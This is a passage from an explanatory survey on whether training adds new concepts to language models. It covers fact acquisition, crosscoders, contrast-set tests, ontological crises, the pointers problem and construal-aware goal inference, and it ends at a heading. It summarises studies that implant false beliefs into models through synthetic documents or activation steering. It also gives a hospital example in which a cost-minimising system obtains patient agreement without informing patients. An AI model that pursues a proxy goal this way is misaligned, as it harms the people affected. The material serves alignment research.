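Studies of facts have measured how much training a model needs to learn a fact, instead of counting bits. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the official identifiers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The model knew 22 of them at the start. Before training, they sampled the model's answer for each term 50 times and counted a fact as latent if at least one answer was right.

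The model learned the latent facts after 2.9 passes through the lessons on average, and the others after 11.4. Latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of speed, ahead of how often the term or its identifier appeared in medical papers. After adjusting for how common the terms and identifiers were, the model learned latent facts at about 2.7 times the rate of the others, averaged over training. Latent facts that the model got right in at least a tenth of the samples took one pass on average, and the other latent facts took 3.4.

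Some of this follows from the definition. At the start of training, an answer that the model gives once in 50 samples takes about 5.6 bits to encode, while one that it would give once in a million takes about 20. Training therefore has fewer bits to remove for the first answer, whatever is happening inside the model.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence of elicitation. The researchers trained the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong before training. After training, it gave the right identifier for 22 of them, mostly terms for which it had latent knowledge. The training data did not contain those identifiers, so training had probably made existing knowledge easier to access.

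But fine-tuning also seems to have added facts. After 20 passes, the model had learned about 70 per cent of the medical identifiers for which it had shown no latent knowledge. It could hardly have worked these out, because the identifiers are arbitrary numbers. A few may have been latent after all, since an answer with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each sample would be missing from all 50 samples about 60 per cent of the time. A model can learn the number for ataxia without changing its concept of ataxia, so these results are only indirect evidence about whether training can add concepts.

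Gekhman and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, that models learn facts they don't know more slowly than facts that fit what they do know. As a model eventually learned the unknown facts, it also gave more false answers to other questions. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi likewise found that their model, which knew 43 Gene Ontology identifiers at the start, got more than half of them wrong at some point during training.

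### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Another approach is to look inside the model for its old abilities after fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models that they had pretrained on artificial strings of letters. One task was to count how often a letter such as "a" appeared. They then fine-tuned the models to count "b". For some of the fine-tuning, they made every string contain exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting the "a"s and adding one.

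Models that rarely had to count "b" in pretraining learned the shortcut. They did well on new strings with the same regularity and badly on strings without it. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons from such a model, it went back to counting "a" and lost much of its new skill. Jain and colleagues call the small addition a wrapper because it changes how the model uses an old ability but leaves that ability in place.

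Fine-tuning sometimes taught the intended skill instead of a wrapper. Models with more practice at counting "b" in pretraining learned to count it properly as long as some of the fine-tuning examples broke the regularity. Even models with very little practice could learn it from such examples if the learning rate was high enough.

The researchers also fine-tuned small story-writing models to stop using plot twists, then trained them to use twists again. In one case the share of stories with a twist rose from 12 to 56 per cent after 30 training steps. A model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12 per cent but reached only 31. The first model relearned faster because fine-tuning had suppressed its ability without removing it. But after 3,000 steps the second model had caught up, with twists in 81 per cent of its stories against 75 per cent for the first, so, as with EDL,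 the difference could be seen only during training.

#### Later evidence

David and colleagues found something similar in much larger models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions paired with the right final answer but the reasoning for a different question. Its accuracy on a school mathematics test fell from 77.6 to 23.7 per cent. When they heavily compressed the adapter, accuracy rose to 82.9 per cent, higher than before the training. The model had evidently kept its ability to solve the problems, and the compression removed most of the interference with it. Part of the improvement came simply from weakening the adapter's changes.

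But fine-tuning can also add structure. *From Behavior to Geometry* (2026) examined adapters trained to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. It found that they had created new directions in the model's internal activity, meaning patterns that separate one sense from another, rather than reshaping old ones. The new directions were concentrated in the middle layers and at the words that mattered for the task.

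This counts against the view that fine-tuning only changes how a model uses abilities it already has. It is weaker evidence that training adds new concepts, because the adapted models did well on text like their fine-tuning data but transferred poorly to other kinds of text. A direction that works only on familiar text may track a cue that happens to accompany the right sense in that text.

### Prediction and meaning

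Donoway and colleagues state that EDL measures how well a model predicts labels, not what it understands. A model may predict well because it has grasped the subject, memorised something useful, or found a regularity that happens to hold in the data.

The letter-counting models show how this could mislead a developer. A model that can already count "a" needs very little information to learn to add one, so its EDL would probably be small. The finished model would also score well on new strings from the same source, because they would have the same regularity. The developer would correctly conclude that training had brought out an existing ability, but that ability would be counting the wrong letter.

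A concept that the model has to build from ones it already has could also take few bits to learn. If a model has 1,000 candidate concepts and the new one is a simple combination of three of them, about 27 bits are enough to identify the three. Gradient descent is unlikely to be that efficient, but a low EDL still can't show whether the model already had the concept as a unit or had to build it. A high EDL doesn't show that the concept was absent either, since the bits may have gone into learning exceptions to an older concept.

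Training may even favour an approximation over the right concept. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats the excess as the length of a description of the final model, which can be added to the bits still needed to encode the labels because the model predicts them imperfectly. Suppose that a mixture of permission and honesty takes 20 bits to learn and leaves 0.3 bits per patient, while informed consent takes 450 bits and leaves 0.1. The mixture would have the lower total until the model had seen 2,150 patients, when the saving of 0.2 bits per patient would make up for the extra 430 bits. If the lessons included enough difficult cases to raise the mixture's figure to 0.53 bits per patient, 1,000 patients would be enough. Gradient descent doesn't minimise this total directly, but it may similarly favour concepts that take fewer bits to learn.

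## Telling a new concept from a good approximation

Excess description length can't distinguish a model that has learned a new concept from one that has learned only an approximation. Telling them apart requires tests that concentrate on cases where the old and new concepts give different results. Behavioural tests are the easiest to run, so it makes sense to start with them.

### Pairs of nearly identical cases

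Suppose a judge has 10,000 ordinary hospital cases (the numbers are invented). The patient refused treatment in 1,000 of them, agreed after hearing about the risks in 8,700, and agreed without hearing about the risks in 300. "The patient agreed" therefore matches "the patient gave informed consent" in 9,700 cases, and a model that has only the concept of agreement scores 97 per cent. On a random sample of 100 cases, it would make about three mistakes, which could easily pass for carelessness. About one such sample in 20 would contain no mistakes, since $0.97^{100}\approx 0.048$.

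The judge then writes 100 pairs of cases. Both members of a pair describe the same patient, operation and signature, but the surgeon explained the risks in only one of them. The model labels both members alike, so it gets one of each pair right and scores 50 per cent. The share of pairs in which it gets both members right is even more revealing:

| Model | Ordinary cases | Single members of pairs | Both members right |
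|---|---|---|---|
| Has only the concept of agreement | 97% | 50% | 0% |
| Has informed consent, but slips at random 3% of the time | 97% | 97% | 94% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 25% |

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced tests of this kind for ten language datasets. Experts made small edits to existing test questions, usually so that the right answer changed, and a model passed only if it got every version right. Models did much worse on the edited questions than on the originals, by up to 25 per cent. The experts did not check their edits against a model, to avoid targeting that model's particular mistakes. About a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 test items.

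Gardner and colleagues point out that such a test can show that a model misapplies a concept, but not that it applies the concept correctly everywhere. A model that relies on finding a sentence about risks would pass all 100 pairs. To detect this, the judge needs pairs in which the surgeon always explains the risks, but one patient is too feverish to follow, or her employer threatens to sack her if she refuses. Some edits should leave the right answer unchanged, such as having a nurse explain the risks instead of the surgeon. The pairs also have to stay out of the training data, or the model may learn them as exceptions.

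#### Why a few good answers are not enough

Examiners usually need only a few questions to find out whether a person understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so asking for a definition or a couple of examples will expose the mistake. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person can answer all of them correctly without having the concept. A keystone for people is a valid test for a model only if every way the model could misunderstand the concept is also a way that people misunderstand it.

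One study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. But even when a model had given a correct definition, it misclassified more than a quarter of the examples and failed about 40 per cent of the time when it had to write or edit one. These models, which included GPT-4o, are far weaker than those of late 2026, and some of the failures may reflect poor rhyming or syllable counting rather than a missing concept. Still, the study gives a good reason not to accept a correct definition as evidence that a model has a concept. A judge can guess some of the ways a 1930 model might misunderstand informed consent, because those mistakes would come from the concepts of permission, honesty and bodily right, but the model might also misunderstand it in ways that no person would.

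### When a system chooses the cases

In these tests, the model only labels cases that someone else has chosen. The difference between agreement and informed consent matters much more when a system decides how to obtain the agreement. Suppose that a hospital rewards a system for getting patients to agree at the lowest cost. Explaining the risks takes up a surgeon's time, so the 300 agreements without an explanation are also the cheapest. If the system imitates the cheapest $n$ of the 9,000 agreements, the share of uninformed patients is

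$$\frac{300}{n}\qquad (n\ge 300)$$

Imitating all 9,000 gives 3.3 per cent, imitating the 1,000 easiest to obtain gives 30 per cent, and imitating the 300 easiest gives 100 per cent. The system's concept is the same in all three cases. In ordinary cases, agreement coincided with informed consent only because most surgeons had their own reasons to explain the risks, and those reasons don't apply to a system that selects the easiest ways to get agreement.

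This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on teaching human values to AI, uses the law to argue that an approximate statement of what someone values is "almost never good enough". The hospital example supports a weaker claim. The damage depends on how strongly the system selects and on whether it favours cases where the two concepts differ. If explanations cost nothing, choosing the cheapest agreements would leave the share of uninformed patients at about 3.3 per cent. But protecting people usually costs something, so a system that minimises costs will tend to find the cases where its approximation lets it skip the protection.

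A judge can therefore ask the model to plan the cheapest way to obtain 1,000 agreements, and have people who understand informed consent inspect the plan. If the plan leaves out the explanations to patients, the model may lack the concept, or it may have the concept but pursue agreement anyway because the task rewards it. Asking the model afterwards which of the patients would have given informed consent helps distinguish these cases. If it answers that none would have, the omission came from the model's goal rather than from a faulty concept.

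### Conclusions the lessons did not contain

Someone who has a concept can also draw conclusions from it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) designed tests of this for facts, and a judge could adapt those tests for concepts. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then gave the model tasks for which the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance. They also asked about safety rules in bakery kitchens without mentioning the baking temperature. The trained models generally used the false claims in these tasks.

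After its lessons, the 1930 model could get a similar task, such as drawing up a timetable for a surgical clinic. The judge would check whether the timetable leaves time for patients to hear about the risks and ask questions.

Other questions should move the concept to an unfamiliar setting and leave out words such as "patient", "consent" and "risk". For example, an engineer who wants to drill a well in a village truthfully reads out everything that could go wrong, but in a language nobody there speaks. The villagers nod, and he starts drilling. The judge asks the model whether he has done anything wrong. A model that relies on a mixture of permission and honesty may answer no, because the engineer told the truth and the villagers said yes. If the engineer had lied, the question would be useless as a test, because the model could condemn him using only the older concept of fraud.

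Slocum and colleagues also challenged the models, either by telling a model that its training had included something false or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. A model that had only read the claim in its prompt used it in most tasks but often gave it up when challenged. The models trained on the documents mostly kept their beliefs, unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text, an inconsistency that a single kind of question would not have revealed.

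But a model can keep defending a claim without understanding it, and the claims these models defended were false. A better test of a concept would be to give the model a set of lessons in which one case is mislabeled, and ask which label doesn't fit with the others.

A model can pass all of these tests by working out each answer from concepts it already had. This makes little difference to a patient if the answers are always right, but determining whether training added a concept requires evidence from inside the model.

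### Features that appear only after training

The simplest internal test uses a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's internal activity. A probe can score well by memorising each word's label, so Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, train a second probe on random labels for the same words and subtract its score. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

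To look for representations that training added, researchers compare the same model before and after training. A common tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that processes the activity of both models together. For each text $x$, it calculates a single set of feature strengths $f_j(x)$, most of them zero, and uses them to reconstruct the activity $h(x)$ of each model. Leaving out constant terms,

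$$h^{\text{before}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{before}},\qquad h^{\text{after}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{after}}$$

The directions $d_j^{\text{before}}$ and $d_j^{\text{after}}$ are lists of numbers that describe how feature $j$ appears in each model. If a feature helps reconstruct only the later model's activations, its "before" direction should shrink to nearly zero. Researchers took such features to be concepts that training had introduced.

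#### How many new features survived

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that most of these features were not new. The original crosscoder penalises the length of its directions, which can shrink a weak but real direction to zero. The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model, without increasing the penalty.

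To detect both errors, they measured how strongly the "after" direction of each apparently new feature was present in the earlier model's activity, as a fraction of its strength in the later model. A fraction near zero means the feature is new, and a fraction near one means both models have it. In the table, a feature counts as false if the fraction was above 0.6. The revised crosscoder replaces the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active.

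| Training compared | New features, original method | Of these, false | New features, revised method | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical fine-tuning | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |

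Only 13 of the 3,176 features in the first row met the strictest threshold, a fraction below 0.2. The zeros for reinforcement learning and medical training fit the view that post-training mostly reuses what the model already has, but they don't prove it. In the medical comparison, the revised crosscoder found 13 features that met the strict threshold for being nearly absent from the earlier model, but their "before" directions were too long for them to count as new. Crosscoders also miss a lot. In the first comparison, the activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct explained at least as much of the chat model's behaviour over full responses as the activity it reconstructed.

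The features that survived in Gemma respond to things like harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40 per cent of them respond mainly to the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. The base model's training data surely included text about false statements, so chat training may only have taught the model to detect them in a new place. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts. With the original crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of features with almost the same direction, where one feature was supposedly found only in the base model and the other only in the chat model. In 60 per cent of these pairs, the two features responded mainly to different contexts.

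#### Testing features by switching them on and off

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same models on the same mathematics data, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning. Most features were present both before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning seemed to add many new ones, and reinforcement learning only a few. But the study used the kind of crosscoder that tends to overcount new features, so the large number for supervised fine-tuning is less reliable than the small number for reinforcement learning.

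They also found a few dozen features that mattered for answering questions on other subjects. Switching these off in the trained models made them fail many questions they had previously answered correctly. Strengthening the same features in an untrained model with 7 billion parameters let it correctly answer 56 per cent of the science questions it had previously got wrong in one test. Shi and colleagues conclude that the untrained model had the knowledge but didn't use it. That is plausible for this test, but several of the other gains were close to a third, which is how often a model would correct a wrong answer to a four-option question by switching at random to another option.

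In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) adapted the crosscoder to find small changes, and identified features behind the trained behaviour in all ten models they examined. When they compared two identical copies of a model, the method found no new features, as it should. They then added directions found in the trained models to the activity of the original models. One original model had correctly denied that professional bakers recommend 450 °F for cakes, but it endorsed the claim after they added the direction. Another direction came from a model that had acquired a preference for cats by training on number sequences. It made the original model more enthusiastic about animals in general, without a clear preference for cats.

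If pushing the original model along a direction taken from the trained model makes it behave like the trained one, the ability may have been latent. But the direction consists of thousands of numbers from the trained model, so it could add something that the original model lacked. A failed push is therefore more informative about whether training added something, provided the same method works for concepts the original model is known to have.

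Fine-tuning can add a feature to a small network. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) used a network whose correct features were known in advance. Two fine-tuning methods learned the new feature perfectly, and a third learned it partly, late in training. With the third method, the network's error on new examples was lowest before it had learned the feature. By the time it had, training had distorted its old features and the error had risen. A developer who kept the version with the lowest error would therefore have kept one without the new feature.

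#### New features that are blends of old ones

Even a feature that is clearly new may not be a new concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder may find six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one may find nine features, one for each combination, and use only one to describe the same square. Because an autoencoder's training rewards using few features at a time, it favours a "blue square" feature even though the network represents only "blue" and "square".

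They found the same thing in real language models by training a second autoencoder on the directions the first one found. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The features a researcher finds also depend on how many the autoencoder has room for.

A feature that appears after lessons on informed consent could be a blend of this kind. If the directions for permission, honesty and bodily right are at right angles to one another, and the new direction has length one, a researcher might find

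$$d_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,d_{\text{permission}} + 0.5\,d_{\text{honesty}} + 0.4\,d_{\text{body}} + r$$

The old directions account for $0.49+0.25+0.16=0.90$ of the squared length of the feature's direction, and the remainder $r$ for only 0.10. That small remainder might still be what distinguishes patients who understood from patients who didn't, so these proportions alone don't show that the feature is just a mixture of old concepts. We also need to know when the feature is active. If it responds to any combination of permission and honesty, it is an approximation, but if it responds only when the patient agreed freely and understood what she was agreeing to, it functions as the new concept, even if its direction is mostly made of old ones. The contrast pairs can help test this by showing whether the feature switches on for one member and off for the other.

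### Results that would justify the claim

A judge could reasonably conclude that the 1930 model has the concept of informed consent if it gets both members of nearly every pair right, including kinds of pair that weren't in the lessons. The model should also recognise that the agreements it finds easiest to obtain don't count, and reach the right verdict about the well without the usual words. High scores on ordinary cases add almost no evidence. A single systematic failure, such as accepting the agreement of every patient who was told about the risks but didn't understand them, would show that the model has only an approximation.

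The claim that training added the concept needs more evidence. A copy of the model from before the lessons should fail the same tests but pass equally difficult ones about fraud. Researchers should find a representation in the trained model that tracks informed consent across the pairs and was nearly absent from the earlier copy. Switching off that representation should make the model's verdicts about both the hospital and the village less accurate, but not its verdicts about permission or honesty. The case is stronger if pushing the earlier copy's activity in the same direction doesn't make it give the right verdicts.

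With current tools, a model is more likely to pass the behavioural tests while the internal evidence remains unclear. The judge could then rely on the model's verdicts in cases like those tested, but couldn't tell whether the model had acquired a new concept or was combining old ones each time.

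## What happens when a value is stated in concepts the learner lacks

A model that has learned the concept of informed consent may still not act on it. Suppose developers gave the 1930 model its goal before the lessons, when it had only the concept of agreement. After the lessons, it can distinguish patients who gave informed consent from those who merely agreed, but its goal was stated in terms of agreement, so it is unclear how the goal applies to each group. Researchers have studied this problem in agents that change their own model of the world, in machines that help people whose model of the world differs from the machine's, and in machines that infer people's goals by watching them.

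### An agent that changes its model of the world

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so the goal no longer determines which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Stating the goal precisely may not prevent one. The essay *ontology identification* discusses a machine meant to make as much diamond as possible, and warns that even a hand-written rule for measuring the amount of diamond could fail.

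De Blanc rejects defining the goal over the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal. Doing so could avoid the crisis, because the inputs stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes. But developers care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may learn to manipulate.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Let $U$ be the utility function, which gives each state $s$ in the old model a value. A mapping $\phi$ takes each state $x$ in the new model back to the old one. Since a new state may not match any single old state, $\phi$ gives a probability for each of them. The carried-over utility is $U'(x)=U(\phi(x))$, or written out as an average,

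$$U'(x)=\sum_{s}\phi(s\mid x)\,U(s)$$

Suppose the old model had only the states "safe", with value 1, and "harmed", with value 0. If $\phi$ maps a new state 70 per cent to "safe" and 30 per cent to "harmed", the new state's value is $0.7\times 1+0.3\times 0=0.7$. The percentages describe how the new state corresponds to the old ones, not the chance that the patient is safe. The agent may know exactly which new state the patient is in.

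#### Finding the mapping

De Blanc finds $\phi$ by comparing how the two models behave. Each model has a finite number of states. A table $T^a$ gives the probabilities of moving between states after action $a$, and a table $A$ gives the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, a program looks for $\phi$ and a second mapping $\psi$, from old states to new, such that

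$$T_1^a\approx\psi\,T_0^a\,\phi,\qquad A_1\approx A_0\,\phi$$

and the same with the models swapped. In other words, translating a new state into the old model, predicting what will happen there, and translating the result back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It matched the middle position about half with the old second and half with the old third. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other position got 0, as one would hope.

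De Blanc observes that translating a state into the old model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the two end positions, but the middle position, which has no counterpart in the old model, comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time. Otherwise it almost always comes back as one of its neighbours.

#### What the translation loses

If $\phi$ gives two new states the same probabilities, $U'$ gives them the same value, whatever $U$ was. Suppose the old model distinguished only patients who agreed (value 1) from patients who refused (value 0). The new model also distinguishes patients who understood what they agreed to from those who didn't. If $\phi$ maps both of these groups to "agreed", both get a value of 1. The agent can now predict which patients will understand, but under $U'$ it has no reason to prefer that they do.

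The mapping might separate the two groups if they behave differently later. For example, if patients who hadn't understood withdrew more often, as patients who refused would, $\phi$ might map them partly to "refused". This would lower the value assigned to their state, but by an amount that depends on how they behave afterwards, not on whether anyone wronged them. And since $U'$ is an average of old values, an agent that discovers a kind of harm its old model couldn't describe can't rate it as worse than the worst state in its old model.

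De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for finite models with the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. The program also found several solutions that no small change would improve, so an agent's new goal could depend on which one its search reached.

Such crises might also never occur. If developers state an agent's goal and its prior (its initial beliefs) in the same ontology, the agent never abandons that ontology. When observations surprise it, it either builds a model of the surprising world from its old concepts or becomes more and more confused. Its goal still applies, so it never has to translate the goal into new concepts. The developers still have a problem, though, because the goal may no longer correspond to anything they care about. It's also unclear how well either picture fits a language model, because nobody writes its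 goal or beliefs in an explicit ontology.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* concerns two minds instead of one. It represents a person as an ideal reasoner with a model of the world made up of variables $X$, who chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$E[\,u(X)\mid do(a)\,]$$

the expected value of $u(X)$ if the person does $a$. Most of the variables are things that the person infers and never observes directly, such as whether somebody else is happy. Wentworth calls them latent variables, which has nothing to do with latent concepts in a language model.

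People's values concern the actual state of the variables in their models of the world, not their estimates of those variables. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out whether it is true. But the variables belong to the person's model, and may match nothing in the world or in the model of a machine that is trying to help. The machine may make poor predictions if it uses the person's model, but its own model may lack the variables that the person's utility function $u$ takes as inputs.

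Wentworth opens with the example of a machine that learns what someone values by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is happening in a remote country. He notices it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and he ranks those worlds low. The machine concludes that he wants genocides to stay out of the news. Asking him to rank the machine's actions instead wouldn't solve the problem, because he can't predict all their effects. The actions may not even fit his model of the world, just as genetic engineering might not have fit a premodern thinker's.

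This example mainly shows the danger of relying on people's estimates, since the machine could have a good concept of genocide. A better example of missing concepts is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, what should the machine do?

#### Ghosts and depression

Abram Demski's follow-up essay, also called *The Pointers Problem*, gives an example that makes it harder to argue that the learner need do nothing. Nearly everyone in an imagined society tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and they use this to justify honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives. When they learn that there are no ghosts, they could keep the rules and drop the explanation. They could drop everything that the ghosts had justified and keep only things like physical pleasure and dancing. Or they could try to work out what they would have valued without the belief in ghosts.

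If people's existing beliefs determine how they would react, a machine could learn their reaction from them. The hard case is when people don't trust their own reaction and need help thinking it through. A machine that simply predicted their reaction and acted on it would be settling a question they consider open.

Demski also asks how a machine could help people get rid of depression if its model contained many interacting symptoms but no single variable for depression. He notes that many psychologists think depression is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. The machine shouldn't just convince people that they are cured, and it shouldn't go back to their cruder model, which would make it less effective. Wentworth looks for a faithful translation between the two models. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, and that in that case the machine should recognise this instead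 of acting on the best one it can find.

He proposes instead that the machine use models that people themselves believe track what they care about. A patient might trust a prizewinning psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed she is more than her own, even if she couldn't follow his theory of depression. She trusts it because she expects his estimates to match the truth, whether or not they match hers. This lets the machine's concepts improve on people's own while people still decide what counts as an improvement. The risk is that people may trust the wrong expert, or a machine that has only learned to seem expert.

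#### A vague model with detailed versions

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* treats the person's model as fixed, although people learn, as Vanessa Kosoy points out in a review published with it. In her proposal, an agent starts with a deliberately vague model, which gives only ranges for the probabilities of what happens next. The reward $r$ depends on the states of this vague model. Every hypothesis the agent considers is a more detailed version of it, with a mapping $\iota$ from detailed states to vague ones, so the reward in a detailed state $s$ is $r(\iota(s))$.

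This is the same operation as de Blanc's $U(\phi(x))$, but each hypothesis comes with its own mapping, so the agent can learn a lot about the world without an ontological crisis. However, the vague model can never change. If it doesn't distinguish patients who understood from those who didn't, the reward won't either, however detailed the agent's hypotheses become.

### When translation is guaranteed

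Some concepts should survive almost any change of model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this is certain. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants to know that Bob's variable will always determine hers, whichever one he uses. Her variable $\Lambda$ has to meet two conditions:

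$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

The condition on the left, mediation, means that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Bob's variable must also meet this condition. The condition on the right, redundancy, means that Alice could work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone. If she can, $\Lambda$ is something the two parts have in common, so any variable that accounts for everything they have in common must determine it. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable, and each of these has to determine $\Lambda$.

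Temperature approximately meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about those of a distant one. So if de Blanc's agent adopts a quantum model that accounts for what the chunks have in common, the new model will contain nearly all the information needed to work out the temperature, whether or not it mentions atoms, and the agent could keep its goal.

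The result holds even without an exact match. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each batch. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about which side was more common in the first is 0.058 bits. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias can then work out the more common side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

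Many things people value probably fail the redundancy condition. In a later comment on his essay, Wentworth imagines people who pay to have their names etched on a plaque on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. They would mind if someone left their names off, but they might never find out, because nothing else records what the plaque says. A patient's understanding may be similar. If $X_1$ is the record of her conversation with the surgeon and $X_2$ is the record of her recovery, each record alone would have to show whether she understood, and often neither does. A particular learner might still have a variable that determines whether she understood, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, so developers would have to check.

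Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent doesn't always exist, and that two agents would still have to find out which words refer to which variables. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work in this area for offering too few precise examples and connecting the mathematics to them only loosely. Examples such as gases, coins and dice are also very different from concepts such as consent or cruelty.

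### Inferring goals without knowing the concepts

So far, the learner has had the value in some form, and the question was how to carry it over. Developers may instead want a machine to work out what people value from what they do. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning. An observer sees someone's path $\zeta$ through a task and infers the reward $R$ that the person was pursuing:

$$P(R\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R)\,P(R)$$

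To calculate $P(\zeta\mid R)$, the observer normally assumes that the person planned with an accurate picture of how actions work, $T$. Rane and colleagues allow for a simplified picture $\tilde T$, called a construal, which leaves out some of the concepts that matter. The observer then infers the reward and the construal together:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

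In their example, Alice prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise any of the buildings are unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

#### A worked example

Rane and colleagues modeled this with mazes that had a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks. Some blocks had a notch that people could walk through, but not everyone noticed. In the hardest case, a simulated person preferred pink but didn't notice the notches. She reached pink in the one maze where the way was open and went to yellow in the other two.

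A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose that in each maze, people go where their preferences and beliefs would lead them 95 per cent of the time, and that all the possibilities start equally likely.

| Hypothesis | Probability of pink, yellow, yellow |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | $0.95\times0.05\times0.05\approx0.002$ |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | $0.05\times0.95\times0.95\approx0.045$ |
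| Prefers pink, doesn't notice | $0.95\times0.95\times0.95\approx0.857$ |
| Prefers yellow, doesn't notice | $0.05\times0.95\times0.95\approx0.045$ |

An observer who assumes that everyone notices the notches considers only the top two rows and gives a 5 per cent probability that she prefers pink, while an observer who considers all four rows gives about 90 per cent. In the actual simulations, which used whole paths, the model that inferred only rewards assigned high probability to the wrong answer in this case, while the joint model was right. When the simulated person understood notches, the two models did about equally well.

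The paper also derives a limit on how much reward an observer could lose by ignoring construals:

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\left\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\right\rVert_1$$

Here $|R|^{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. The last factor measures the biggest mismatch between the real task and the construal. Its maximum is 2, which it reaches if someone mistakes a single passable notch for a wall. In that case, for any $\gamma$ above one half, the formula allows a larger loss than the rewards make possible. The simulations are therefore much better evidence that ignoring construals does harm than the formula is.

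#### The experiment with people

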